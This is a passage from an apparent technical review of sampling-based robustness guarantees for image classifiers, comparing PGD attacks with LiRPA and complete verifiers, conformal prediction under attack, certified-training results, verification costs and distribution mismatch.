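When the disturbance is random noise and there is no attacker, a more useful quantity is the adversarial density of an input, which Baluta and colleagues define as the fraction of points around it that are adversarial. Random sampling can bound this fraction without any attack or proof. They found that the largest radius with a very low density correlates strongly with the radii that gradient-based attacks find. That radius can therefore help to compare networks, but it does not replace r*, because a ball with a low density can still contain adversarial points and an attacker needs only one. For example, only about 1% of the points in the toy network's ball of radius 0.51 are adversarial.

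### The same requirement in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to turn a sample into a guarantee about new inputs, and it needs sound bounds for the same reason. It returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It first computes a score for each image in a labelled calibration set, usually 1 minus the softmax value of the correct class, and then picks a threshold so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

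The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and an attacker can violate that assumption by raising the score of the correct class. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) offers two remedies, both based on bounds from auto_LiRPA.

One remedy is to run the verifier on each new image. The verifier computes a lower bound on each class's score over the ball around the received image, and a class is included if its bound is at or below the threshold. The original, unattacked image lies in this ball, so the lower bound for the correct class cannot exceed that class's score on the original image. That score is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, so the correct class is guaranteed to be included at least that often.

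The other remedy applies the verifier to the calibration images. It replaces each image's score with an upper bound on the score over the ball around that image, which raises the threshold enough to allow for any attack up to the ball's radius. New images then need no verification.

PGD could not replace the verifier in either proof. When PGD searches a ball for the lowest score, it may stop above the true minimum, and the prediction set can then leave out the correct class. When it searches for the highest score, it may stop below the true maximum, which makes the threshold too small. If we calibrate on PGD-attacked images, we get a guarantee for new images attacked in the same way, much like the guarantee from the PGD version of the robustness map. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies this approach and uses an approximation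 for small perturbations to relate coverage to the difference in strength between the calibration attack and the test-time attack.

Jeary and colleagues use PGD only to attack the test images. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 90%, the prediction sets from ordinary conformal prediction contained the correct class 87.8% of the time under attack. Verifying new images raised this to 98.6%, and verifying calibration images raised it to 99.5%. The sets also grew, from an average of 1.7 of the ten classes to 4.5 and 5.0 respectively. Coverage so far above the target suggests that the method is overcautious, and loose bounds probably contribute to this. Jeary and colleagues expect the bounds from incomplete verifiers to be too loose to be useful for large networks.

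An occasional loose bound affects conformal prediction much less than it affects the robustness map. The conformal threshold is a quantile, so one useless bound among the 4,500 calibration images shifts it by at most one place in the sorted list of scores. In the robustness map, one useless bound can reduce the radius to zero.

Later methods get their bounds from other sources but still require them to be sound. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input so that the distribution of scores can change only slowly as the input moves. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use smoothing to calibrate a test that takes one run of the network, such as whether the confidence exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future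 inputs pass the test even though an attacker has changed their class. Passing the test does not prove that a new input is robust, but the 5% limit holds for every attack of the permitted size because the calibration uses bounds that cover the whole ball.

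## What have experiments shown about the two checks?

Blohm and colleagues tested their guarantees on 40 networks. They chose four architectures, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and trained ten networks of each, five normally and five with TRADES. Training used four fifths of the training images, and the sample for the guarantee came from the remaining fifth. That fifth contains only 12,000 images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, so they drew from it repeatedly and added new random noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 per pixel to each draw. They then built a robustness map and tested it on 10,000 new images. Repeating this with several random seeds gave 230 runs.

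### Did the guarantees hold on unseen images?

In the first test, Blohm and colleagues took the test images with at least confidence κ, for each κ up to κ_max, and calculated the share whose reported radius was below M(κ). The largest of these shares should stay below ε/p_min, which is 1% for PGD and 5% for LiRPA. They also counted the test images whose radius was below the map's value at the image's own confidence. For 10,000 images, the bound |M|ε allows an average of one such image per step of the map with PGD and 25 per step with LiRPA.

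| Check | Network | Training | Worst share | Most images below the map | Steps in the map | Runs that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRPA | FeedForward, MNIST | normal | 0.00% | 0 | 13–15 | 25 of 25 |
| LiRPA | ConvBig, MNIST | normal | 0.00% | 0 | 5 | 15 of 15 |
| LiRPA | FeedForward, MNIST | TRADES | 0.13% | 7 | 6–9 | 25 of 25 |
| LiRPA | ConvBig, MNIST | TRADES | 0.34% | 44 | 3–4 | 13 of 15 |
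| PGD | FeedForward, MNIST | normal | 0.02% | 2 | 38–46 | 25 of 25 |
| PGD | FeedForward, MNIST | TRADES | 1.65% | 4 | 14–22 | 19 of 25 |
| PGD | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | normal | 0.14% | 8 | 3 | 17 of 25 |
| PGD | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | normal | 0.00% | 0 | 4–5 | 25 of 25 |
| PGD | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 0.15% | 4 | 24–42 | 25 of 25 |
| PGD | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1.70% | 9 | 26–60 | 22 of 25 |

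The guarantees held in 211 of the 230 runs: 78 of 80 with LiRPA and 133 of 150 with PGD. The LiRPA runs had much looser limits and mostly involved different networks, so their higher success rate isn't evidence that LiRPA gives more reliable guarantees. Only the FeedForward architecture was tested with both checks. For its normally trained versions, the guarantees held in every run with either check. For its TRADES versions, they held in all 25 runs with LiRPA and 19 of 25 with PGD.

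Even that comparison favours LiRPA. Its worst share of 0.13% would also have met the 1% limit, but its map stops at a lower confidence level. More images reach that level, so a single bad image changes the share less than it does at the top of a PGD map.

LiRPA's two failures appear to come from an error in the evaluation, in which Blohm and colleagues allowed 10 images per step instead of 25 (10,000 × 2.5·10⁻³). The highest count in any LiRPA run was 44, on a map with at least three steps, for which the bound allows at least 75. No worst share came near 5%, so all 80 LiRPA runs were consistent with the theorem.

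That leaves 17 violations with PGD. Five of the six on the FeedForward network came from a single split of the data, and Blohm and colleagues report a similar pattern for ResNet20. They suggest that the noisy images from those splits differed from the test images, and they prove a weaker guarantee for that case. Without these two groups of runs, there are 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the 1% that δ allows. Their explanation is plausible, but removing the groups with the most violations lowers the rate whatever caused them.

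Chance probably contributed as well. Only about 130 of the 10,000 test images can be expected to reach κ_max in the PGD setting, so two bad images among them already make 1.5%. Blohm's thesis, which reports earlier runs with slightly looser limits, has a good example. One MNIST network had a worst share of 1.92% against a limit of 1.44%, and two bad images among 104 would produce exactly that figure. (The guarantees held in 62 of the 64 runs in the thesis, and both failures involved PGD.)

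The count of images below the map is just as noisy. The normally trained versions of ResNet20 had maps with three steps, so the limit was three images. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, more than three images would fall below the map by chance in about a third of runs.

### Why the test could not reveal missed adversarial examples

Blohm and colleagues tested each guarantee with the same check that had produced it, so a test image can count as a success even if PGD missed an adversarial example for it. The 133 successful runs are good evidence that PGD radii measured on one set of images predict PGD radii on another, but they provide no evidence about the miss rate μ.

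The broken check that returns 0.5 for every input would have passed all 230 runs, because its map would be 0.5 everywhere, no test image would fall below it, and both measures would be zero.

To test a PGD map against the true radii, we would need a stronger check than PGD, such as AutoAttack or a complete verifier. For each test image, we could look up M(κ) and use the stronger check to search the ball of that radius. Any adversarial example it found would be a real violation, even if PGD had missed it. This would take at most 10,000 searches at one radius each, far fewer than the 989,534 radius measurements used to build the map.

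Using the same check twice does less harm with LiRPA than with PGD, because a sound verifier may underestimate a robust radius but never overestimates it. So the 44 images below one ConvBig map could all be robust, and attacking them would have been a quick way to look for real failures.

### Two maps for one architecture

Only the FeedForward network has maps from both checks that we can compare. Blohm and colleagues publish the radii of these maps only as plots, but they tabulate the number of steps. The thesis lists the results by random seed. For three TRADES networks with the same training settings, the PGD maps had 57, 55 and 38 steps, and the LiRPA maps had 20, 17 and 10. On the second of these networks, the complete verifier Marabou gave a map with 5 steps.

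The number of steps depends on how finely the search measures radii and on the sample size, so fewer steps do not mean a less robust network. A binary search with six queries can return at most 64 different radii, and Marabou's search with four queries can return at most 16, so many inputs share a radius and their steps merge. PGD measures distances much more finely and also had a far larger sample.

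The number of steps, |M|, matters because |M|ε bounds the probability that a new input falls below the map. Blohm writes that the map's radius is correct for a new input with at least about 98% probability in every experiment. This is true for PGD, whose longest map had 73 steps, giving a bound of 1.1%. For LiRPA, 20 steps at the thesis's ε of 0.36% give a bound of 7.2%, so the guaranteed probability is only about 93%.

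Blohm concludes from the PGD plots that the TRADES network is much more robust than the normal one for confident predictions but less robust for unconfident ones, and suggests combining the two networks by choosing between them based on confidence. If the pattern is real, it is a useful finding that a single robustness score would not show. But PGD can overestimate robustness, particularly for TRADES networks, so it would be worth confirming the pattern with a stronger attack or a complete verifier before relying on it.

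### How often do attacks and proofs disagree?

Other researchers have run an attack and a verifier on the same networks, usually at a fixed radius. They report the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the attack cannot break, and the share that it classifies correctly and the verifier can prove robust. The difference is the share of undecided images. Both shares count a misclassified image as a failure, unlike the definition used for the robustness map.

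In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) measured both shares for two ways of training the same seven-layer architecture. The teacher networks trained only on adversarial examples found by PGD. The student networks trained on a mixture of adversarial examples and interval bounds, with an extra loss term that favored internal features similar to the teacher's. The attack was AutoAttack, and the verifier was a complete search with up to ten minutes per image.

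| Training | Dataset and radius | Attack fails | Proof succeeds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for verification | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19% |
| for verification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35% |
| for verification | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69% |
| for verification | ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 18.35% | 14.12% | 4.23% |
| only against attacks | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | about 72% |
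| only against attacks | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% | about 42% |
| only against attacks | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | about 17% |
| only against attacks | ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% | about 25% |

The teachers resist AutoAttack slightly better than the students, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about three of the four teachers. Teachers and students have the same architecture, so network size cannot explain the difference.

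The differences for the teachers are approximate because De Palma verified them only on the first 500 test images. On TinyImageNet, one student's certified share was 32.6% on those images, while its share against the attack was 32.3% on the whole test set. The certified share could not be higher if both were measured on the same images. An error of that size barely matters for a gap of 72 points, but it makes the teachers' smaller gaps uncertain.

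These gaps also put an upper limit on how often the attack misses. A missed adversarial example can only belong to an undecided image, because the verifier has proved that the others have none. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack therefore misses adversarial examples on at most about 1.35% of test images for a student network. For the teacher, the limit is about 42%, which is too high to be useful. So we can confirm an attack's reliability mainly on networks where proofs already work well.

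Exact verification, where feasible, can determine whether the undecided images are robust. In 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images for one MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1, and proved the rest robust. On larger networks, even current complete searches run out of time on some images, as De Palma's table shows.

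### How much of the gap comes from loose bounds?

De Palma's verifier had ten minutes per image and could split cases, whereas Blohm and colleagues' LiRPA check relies on the linear bounds alone. Kaulen and colleagues provide a closer comparison in their re-evaluation of certified training. They retrained networks with published settings and ran plain CROWN and an attack on each. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

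| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack fails | CROWN succeeds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 57.50% | 53.21% | 4.29% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 57.82% | 53.97% | 3.85% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 64.06% | 46.29% | 17.77% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 68.76% | 50.09% | 18.67% |

IBP and CROWN-IBP train on bounds over the whole ball. MTL-IBP adds a loss on adversarial examples, while SABR computes bounds only over a smaller box around an adversarial example. Both changes improve accuracy but make the network harder to verify. In the paper that proposed the MTL-IBP settings, a complete search certified 63.24% of the test images on the paper's own trained network. Judging by that figure, CROWN's loose bounds account for about 13 of the 19 undecided points.

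The best network for a fast check can differ from the best one for a complete search. CROWN certifies 79% of the images that the IBP network classifies correctly, but only 63% of those the MTL-IBP network classifies correctly. Someone who plans to check tens of thousands of inputs with plain linear bounds might prefer the IBP network despite its lower accuracy.

At 8/255, the undecided share is between 2.6% and 5.7% for all four methods, which leaves fewer cases for a complete search to resolve. Kaulen and colleagues also compared how fast and complete verification rank networks by certified share. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across twelve combinations of dataset, radius and training method, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, over ten networks. A higher certified share from linear bounds therefore does not always mean that a network is more robust, even among networks trained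 with the same method.

The published certified shares may also be too high for new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison. When they used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse.

None of these shares is high enough for a 5% guarantee that covers all inputs. Of the images that De Palma's student classifies correctly, about 79% have proofs at 2/255, and AutoAttack breaks about 13%. Even with a perfect check, there would therefore be too many failures at that radius. A guarantee is possible only at a smaller radius, or at a confidence level where far fewer images are fragile.

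Blohm and colleagues' networks are more like the teachers than the students. Blohm and colleagues ran LiRPA only on MNIST. De Palma's results suggest that it would certify very little on their TRADES networks for CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, although the map could still be above zero at much smaller radii.

### How much do results vary between training runs?

A certified share can also depend heavily on the random seed used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images, with five minutes per query. Across the ten networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the certified share at a radius of 0.007 averaged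 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

The choice of radius exaggerates this result. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in radius, one seventh of the radius tested. Two networks whose radii differ by 15% can have very different certified shares if most of those radii are close to the threshold.

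The certified share also counts a query that times out as a failure, just like one with a counterexample. Seeds with a lower share may therefore have produced networks that are more fragile, or ones that are equally robust but harder to verify.

Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that classify images of the surface of Mars by whether they show frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. With only 100 images, chance alone can move a network's result by about five points, so part of this variation may come from the choice of images. To test whether seeds that did better on some images would also do better on others, they split the images into two halves. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 for MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 for Mars. Picking the best seed on one set of Mars images would therefore be a poor way to find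 a network that does well on others.

Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing, because the largest gain in the eleven papers they surveyed was 9.85 points. That conclusion is too strong for networks trained for verification. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their methods with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy, from six training runs, extended at most 0.5 points either side. Le and Cao, by contrast, used ordinary training, where verifiability is largely a by-product.

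A verifier can also prove robustness at much larger radii for networks trained for verification than for normally trained ones. Le and Cao's MNIST networks lose most of their certificates between 0.006 and 0.008. With the same verifier and time limit, Kaulen and colleagues certify about 94% of test images at 0.3, a radius around 40 times as large, on networks trained for verification. Part of this gap reflects a difference in actual robustness, because normally trained networks also fail against attacks at 0.3.

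Le and Cao's results give anyone who retrains a network regularly a good reason to repeat the whole sampling procedure each time. The theorem applies to the network that produced the radii, and retraining with a new seed can change the radii even when accuracy stays the same.

### What do the radii look like across many inputs?

The share of inputs certified at one radius does not show whether the others fail narrowly or by a wide margin. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore used a complete verifier to estimate a robustness radius for each input. They ran queries at several radii in parallel and stopped any that a finished query had made unnecessary. For example, a proof at radius 0.02 also holds at 0.01, which makes the query at 0.01 unnecessary.

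For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. This is mildly encouraging for Blohm and colleagues, who sampled from part of the training data and tested on the test set, although the noise they added is a separate complication.

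We can also use a log-normal distribution to estimate how much a larger sample lowers the map. Suppose a perfect check measured radii with a median of 0.03, and their natural logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.5. The smallest of 31,635 radii would typically be about 0.0041, and the smallest of 989,534 about 0.0028. The lowest step of the map would fall by roughly a third from the larger sample alone.

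A fitted log-normal curve cannot replace the large sample, because the map depends on the far tail, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Bosman and colleagues used detects errors poorly. Most of the distributions for adversarially trained networks did not look log-normal.

Bosman and colleagues also found that inputs with a large radius in one network tend to have a large radius in others, though some images that needed only a small change to fool one network needed a much larger change to fool another. A list of fragile images from one network can therefore help in choosing which images to examine in the next, but the next network still needs its own checks.

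On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to produce dependable distributions for the convolutional networks. Timeouts left wide gaps between the largest radius at which the verifier could prove robustness and the smallest at which it found an adversarial example. Adversarial training generally increased the computation needed, even though it made the networks significantly more robust.

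## What does a guarantee cost with each check, and when do more samples stop helping?

The time to build a guarantee is the number of sampled inputs multiplied by the time per check. Blohm and colleagues used a smaller sample for the slower check. They ran everything on one desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3080 graphics card and reported the average time per run in minutes. Dividing these rounded times by the sample size gives an estimate of the time per check.

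| Check and network | Inputs | Run, normal training | Per input | Run, TRADES | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRPA, FeedForward | 31,635 | 8.3 min | 16 ms | 8.3 min | 16 ms |
| LiRPA, ConvBig | 31,635 | 245 min | 0.46 s | 246 min | 0.47 s |
| PGD, FeedForward | 989,534 | 0.2 min | 12 µs | 0.3 min | 18 µs |
| PGD, ResNet20 | 989,534 | 4.5 min | 0.27 ms | 133.4 min | 8 ms |
| PGD, VGG11 | 989,534 | 38.8 min | 2.4 ms | 308 min | 19 ms |

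The smallest times are the least certain because of rounding. A run reported as "0.2 minutes" could have taken anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 minutes, which puts the check between 9 and 15 microseconds per image. These times are averages over many images that the graphics card processes at once, since no single image could go through up to 200 gradient steps that quickly.

FeedForward is the only network with times for both checks. With normal training, LiRPA takes about 1,300 times as long per input as PGD. The whole LiRPA run takes about 40 times as long as the PGD run, even with a sample 31 times smaller.

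PGD's running time depends heavily on how robust the network is. TRADES training makes the run about 30 times longer on ResNet20 and 8 times longer on VGG11, probably because the attack stops at the first adversarial example, so a fragile input takes a few steps and a robust one can take all 500. LiRPA's binary search needs the same number of queries regardless of their results, and its running time hardly changes.

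At the stricter settings used for PGD, one LiRPA run would take about 4.3 hours on FeedForward and 5.3 days on ConvBig. The FeedForward time is less than the 5.1 hours that PGD took on the TRADES version of VGG11, so Blohm and colleagues could have used these settings with proofs on their small network. Their 50 LiRPA runs on FeedForward would have taken nine days in total, and their 30 runs on ConvBig more than five months, but a developer who wants to certify one network needs only one run.

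An attack is also fast only if it doesn't search much. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) reports that AutoAttack took between 3.6 and 61 seconds per image on 17 CIFAR-10 networks, depending on the network. At those speeds, 989,534 images would take between 41 days and almost two years. The networks and graphics card differ from those of Blohm and colleagues, so the times are not directly comparable, but a user who replaces PGD with a strong ensemble of attacks can easily spend more computing time than linear bounds would need on a small network.

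### Making an expensive check affordable

The largest reduction in computation comes from accepting a weaker guarantee, one that holds only for a confidence κ and a radius ρ fixed in advance. For ε = 10⁻⁴, this takes 46,050 inputs instead of 989,534. The user also doesn't have to measure each input's radius, because one query at ρ shows whether the input passes. If a binary search takes six queries, as in one of Blohm and colleagues' set-ups, one query takes about a sixth of the time. On ConvBig, the two changes together cut the estimated 5.3 days to about an hour.

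If only the conditional probability at that one threshold matters, 459 confident inputs are enough for a 1% bound. Checking them on ConvBig would take LiRPA about 36 seconds, plus the time to run the network on inputs that aren't confident enough.

Choosing ρ is difficult because the guarantee is lost if any input fails at a value that is too large, but a value that is too small makes the guarantee weaker than necessary. A small pilot sample can suggest a sensible value, as long as the user then draws fresh inputs for the guarantee itself.

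A full robustness map doesn't need a binary search for every input either, since it records only the smallest radius at or above each confidence level. We can use this as follows:

1. Sort the sampled inputs by confidence, highest first.
2. Find the radius of the first input by binary search.
3. For each later input, ask only whether the verifier can certify the smallest radius found so far.
4. If it can, move on, because this input cannot lower the map. If it cannot, search for the input's radius below that value.

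The number of searches then equals the number of steps in the map, including any above κ_max. ConvBig's maps had three to five steps up to κ_max. Nearly all of the 31,635 inputs would need one query instead of six, which would cut the run from about four hours to about 40 minutes without weakening the guarantee.

### Verifying similar inputs together

Complete verifiers need far more computation per input than linear bounds, so sharing work between inputs helps them more. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that proves several balls robust at once.

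Drawing one box around several images does not achieve this. Even the two most similar images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in some pixel, far more than the radii people want to verify. A box that contains both also contains many images that belong to neither ball, and the network will classify some of these differently. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tried this method on 100 images of the same digit, they proved at most two balls robust in ten hours.

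BaVerLy joins the balls later, inside the network, where images of the same class have more similar representations:

1. It runs every image through the network and notes which ReLUs are active. Images with similar patterns go into the same batch, because a ReLU that is active for one image and inactive for another becomes unstable when the verifier treats them together.
2. It bounds each ball separately up to a chosen layer.
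3. From there on, it looks for a counterexample in any of the balls with a single mixed integer program. The program keeps the balls apart as alternatives, so it doesn't fill in the space between them.
4. If there is no counterexample, every ball in the batch is robust.
5. If there is one, the program also identifies the ball it came from. BaVerLy verifies that ball on its own, reusing the bounds it already has, and continues with the rest of the batch.

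The bounds from step 2 are loose, so the counterexample in step 5 can be false. The suspect ball therefore gets its own complete check. BaVerLy also learns during the run which batch sizes let it prove the most balls per second. Choosing the sizes at random instead made it 1.5 to 4.5 times slower.

On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify, the one-by-one verifier it builds on, and at most 4.1 times as fast. On the first 100 test images, which mix all the classes, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. Larger sets help because they contain more similar images. In a test with a tiny radius on one network, the time per image with a set of 1,000 was a quarter of the time with a set of 10.

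The table gives time estimates for two sample sizes, based on the average times for four digit classes. Each image gets one query at a fixed radius, and the times are for a server rather than a desktop computer.

| Network and radius | Method | Per 100 images | 459 images | 31,635 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 0.05 | one by one | 2.1 hours | 10 hours | 27 days |
| Small convolutional, 0.05 | batches | 1.3 hours | 6 hours | 17 days |
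| Five layers of 100 ReLUs, 0.03 | one by one | 14 hours | 66 hours | 188 days |
| Five layers of 100 ReLUs, 0.03 | batches | 5.7 hours | 26 hours | 74 days |

A complete check is therefore realistic for a guarantee at one threshold on these networks, but hardly for a whole map. Faster one-by-one checks are probably available, because MIPVerify dates from 2017 and runs on CPUs. The competition allows current verifiers an average of 30 seconds per query on larger fully connected networks, although they don't settle every query in that time. These results don't show how much batching would speed up a tool like α,β-CROWN.

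Batching and keeping a running minimum both make the work on one input depend on the others. The sampling theorem doesn't allow this dependence for attacks. The dependence is harmless for proofs, because we can apply the theorem to the true radius r*, which depends only on the input. If a verifier proves, in any order and with any shortcuts, that every confident input in the sample has r* of at least ρ, then the sample contains no true counterexample, which is all the theorem requires.

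An older way to share work is to store parts of earlier proofs as templates. If the bounds for a new input fall inside a template at some layer, the verifier can stop there. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that this speeds up the underlying incomplete verifier by a factor of at most 1.21, after several hours of preparation. That verifier is also less precise than BaVerLy. On one network it proved 56 of 88 correctly classified images robust, while BaVerLy proved 69.

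### When is a map worth building at all?

Checking a new input directly takes as long as checking a sampled one, and it gives a proof about that input. On ConvBig, building the map takes as long as verifying 31,635 new inputs. If the network will classify fewer inputs than that, verifying each one individually takes less time and establishes more. The map is better for a network that makes millions of predictions or has to answer faster than a verifier can, since looking up a radius takes only one run of the network.

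Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar trade-off with randomised smoothing, where individual proofs take even more computation. On ImageNet, their calibrated test needs one run of the network instead of the 1,950 needed for a certificate. But 56% of images pass the test instead of 70%, and its guarantee holds only on average over future inputs.

Some networks need almost no extra computation to prove robustness at an individual input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) is a tutorial on networks whose design limits how quickly their outputs can change as the input changes, so they return a certified radius without an external verifier. In the toy network, for example, one run gives the margin m, and the input's true radius is at least |m|/2. But a user has to choose such a design before training and cannot add it to an existing network.

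This check takes so little compute that the supply of real inputs, rather than compute, now limits the sample size. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that we know the data distribution only through a finite test set.

### What if the sample differs from real inputs?

All the guarantees so far assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive. Blohm and colleagues also prove a version for when the two distributions differ. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If Λ is 0.001, an event with probability 2% among sampled inputs has a probability between 1.9% and 2.1% among the inputs the network receives.

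The mismatch weakens both halves of the guarantee. A region of counterexamples with probability below ε under the sampling distribution can have a probability of up to ε + Λ among real inputs. And a confidence level that a share p_min of sampled inputs reach may be one that only p_min − Λ of real inputs reach. The bound on the conditional probability therefore rises from ε/p_min to

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

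It applies only if Λ is smaller than p_min, and it is useless if it exceeds 1.

| Mismatch Λ | PGD settings | LiRPA settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.001 | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.005 | no bound | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | no bound | 31.3% |

With perfect sampling, the PGD settings give a bound five times as tight as the LiRPA settings do. Once Λ exceeds about 0.0005, the LiRPA bound is tighter, despite using one-thirtieth as many inputs. This happens because the PGD settings certify confidence levels that as few as 1% of inputs reach, not because one check is an attack and the other a proof. When so few inputs qualify, a mismatch of half a percentage point can mean that half of them are of a kind the sample doesn't represent.

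With a larger p_min of 0.05 and Λ = 0.001, the same 989,534 inputs would give a bound of 2.2% instead of 12.2%, but the map would stop at a lower confidence level.

We can also use the formula to see when a larger sample stops helping. With Λ = 0.001 and p_min = 0.05, the bounds are:

| Inputs | ε | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 31,635 | 0.0025 | 7.1% |
| about 85,000 | 0.001 | 4.1% |
| 989,534 | 0.0001 | 2.2% |
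| unlimited | 0 | 2.0% |

Going from 31,635 inputs to 85,000 lowers the bound by three percentage points. The next 900,000 inputs lower it by less than two, and any more barely change it. As a rule of thumb, making ε much smaller than Λ is of little use.

Λ is unknown. The guarantee only needs the two distributions to be close in confidence and radius, because Blohm and colleagues prove that the distance cannot grow when we reduce each input to these two values. Two very different collections of images can have almost the same confidences and radii. But showing that even the confidences alone agree to within 0.001 takes about 2.6 million real inputs by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, and anyone with that many could use them as the sample instead.

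The real distribution also depends on where the network will be used. Mu and Lim point out that MNIST is an unbiased sample only of the handwriting of American employees and high school students. A map built from MNIST may not hold for a postal service in another country, however many images it uses.

An attacker also creates a mismatch, because the guarantee covers clean inputs drawn from the distribution, not images that have already been altered. Suppose a network has little confidence in its prediction for a clean image, and an attacker changes the image slightly so that the network confidently predicts another class. The robustness map may give a large radius at the new confidence, but the guarantee does not cover the altered image. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting errors on altered inputs while assuming only that the clean inputs behind them resemble the calibration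 set. A user of the robustness map can rely on the radius it gives only when the network's input is clean.

### How much do noisy copies add?

Blohm and colleagues drew all their samples from the 12,000 MNIST and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images they held out, adding fresh noise each time. With the PGD settings, they used each MNIST image about 82 times on average and each CIFAR-10 image about 99 times. With LiRPA, they used each image between two and three times. They acknowledge that this only imitates sampling from the true distribution and may weaken the guarantees.

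The draws are independent if we regard the 12,000 images as fixed, so the theorem applies exactly to new noisy copies of those images. Applying it to new images requires the mismatch formula, which gives no bound if we measure Λ on the images themselves, because Λ is then close to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the two most similar test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, more than ten standard deviations, a new digit will almost never look like a noisy copy of a held-out one, so the two distributions barely overlap.

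The distance in the plane of confidence and radius could still be small. The guarantees held on separate test images in most runs, which suggests that the noise did little damage there. It may even have helped, if noisy images tend to be more fragile than clean ones and so lower the map. But this finding comes from four architectures and one noise level, and the theorem doesn't imply it.

Adding noise also cannot reveal kinds of images that are missing from the held-out set. Suppose one real digit in 10,000 is both confidently classified and fragile because it is written in an unusual way. With 989,534 independent images, the chance of missing all such digits is about e^(−99). With 12,000, it is about e^(−1.2), or 30%, and if the set contains none, noisy copies of ordinary digits are unlikely to produce one. So at ε = 10⁻⁴, the guarantee can be wrong far more often than the 1% that δ is supposed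 to allow.

The LiRPA settings are less affected because 12,000 images are a large part of the required 31,635. The chance that 12,000 independent images would all miss an event with probability 0.25% is e^(−30). But this calculation applies to one region fixed in advance, and covering all regions at once requires more images.

To see what the images can support without any noise, we can solve the sample-size formula for ε instead of s. With 10,000 independent images and δ = 0.01, it gives ε = 0.0072. Dividing by p_min = 0.05 gives a bound of 14.5%, whichever check we use. With the 12,000 MNIST images, it is 12.2%. Simpler guarantees make much better use of the same images:

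| Guarantee from 10,000 independent images | Bound |
|---|---|
| whole map, ε-net theorem, p_min = 0.01 | 72% |
| whole map, ε-net theorem, p_min = 0.05 | 14.5% |
| whole map, strips of confidence, p_min = 0.05 | about 3.1% |
| one threshold that 1% of the images reach | 4.5% |
| one threshold that 5% of the images reach | 0.9% |
| one threshold that half of the images reach | 0.09% |

The last three rows assume that the user fixes the threshold in advance and takes the smallest radius among the images that reach it.

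PGD's speed is hardly an advantage with so few images. By the estimates above, LiRPA would take under three minutes to check 10,000 images on FeedForward and 77 minutes on ConvBig. PGD would finish FeedForward in about a tenth of a second, but the user would have no more independent images to check in the time saved. A user with 10,000 images might as well use LiRPA and get proofs for networks that it can bound well.

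More real images are often easier to get than the standard datasets suggest, because the check needs no labels and can use inputs recorded while a system is in use. The images must be independent, however, and consecutive video frames are not, since ten thousand of them show far fewer than ten thousand scenes. The network must also not have been trained on them. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that, once training has fixed the network, its training inputs are no longer interchangeable with future ones. A user therefore cannot enlarge the sample with the other four fifths of the training set, and holding out more images leaves fewer for training.

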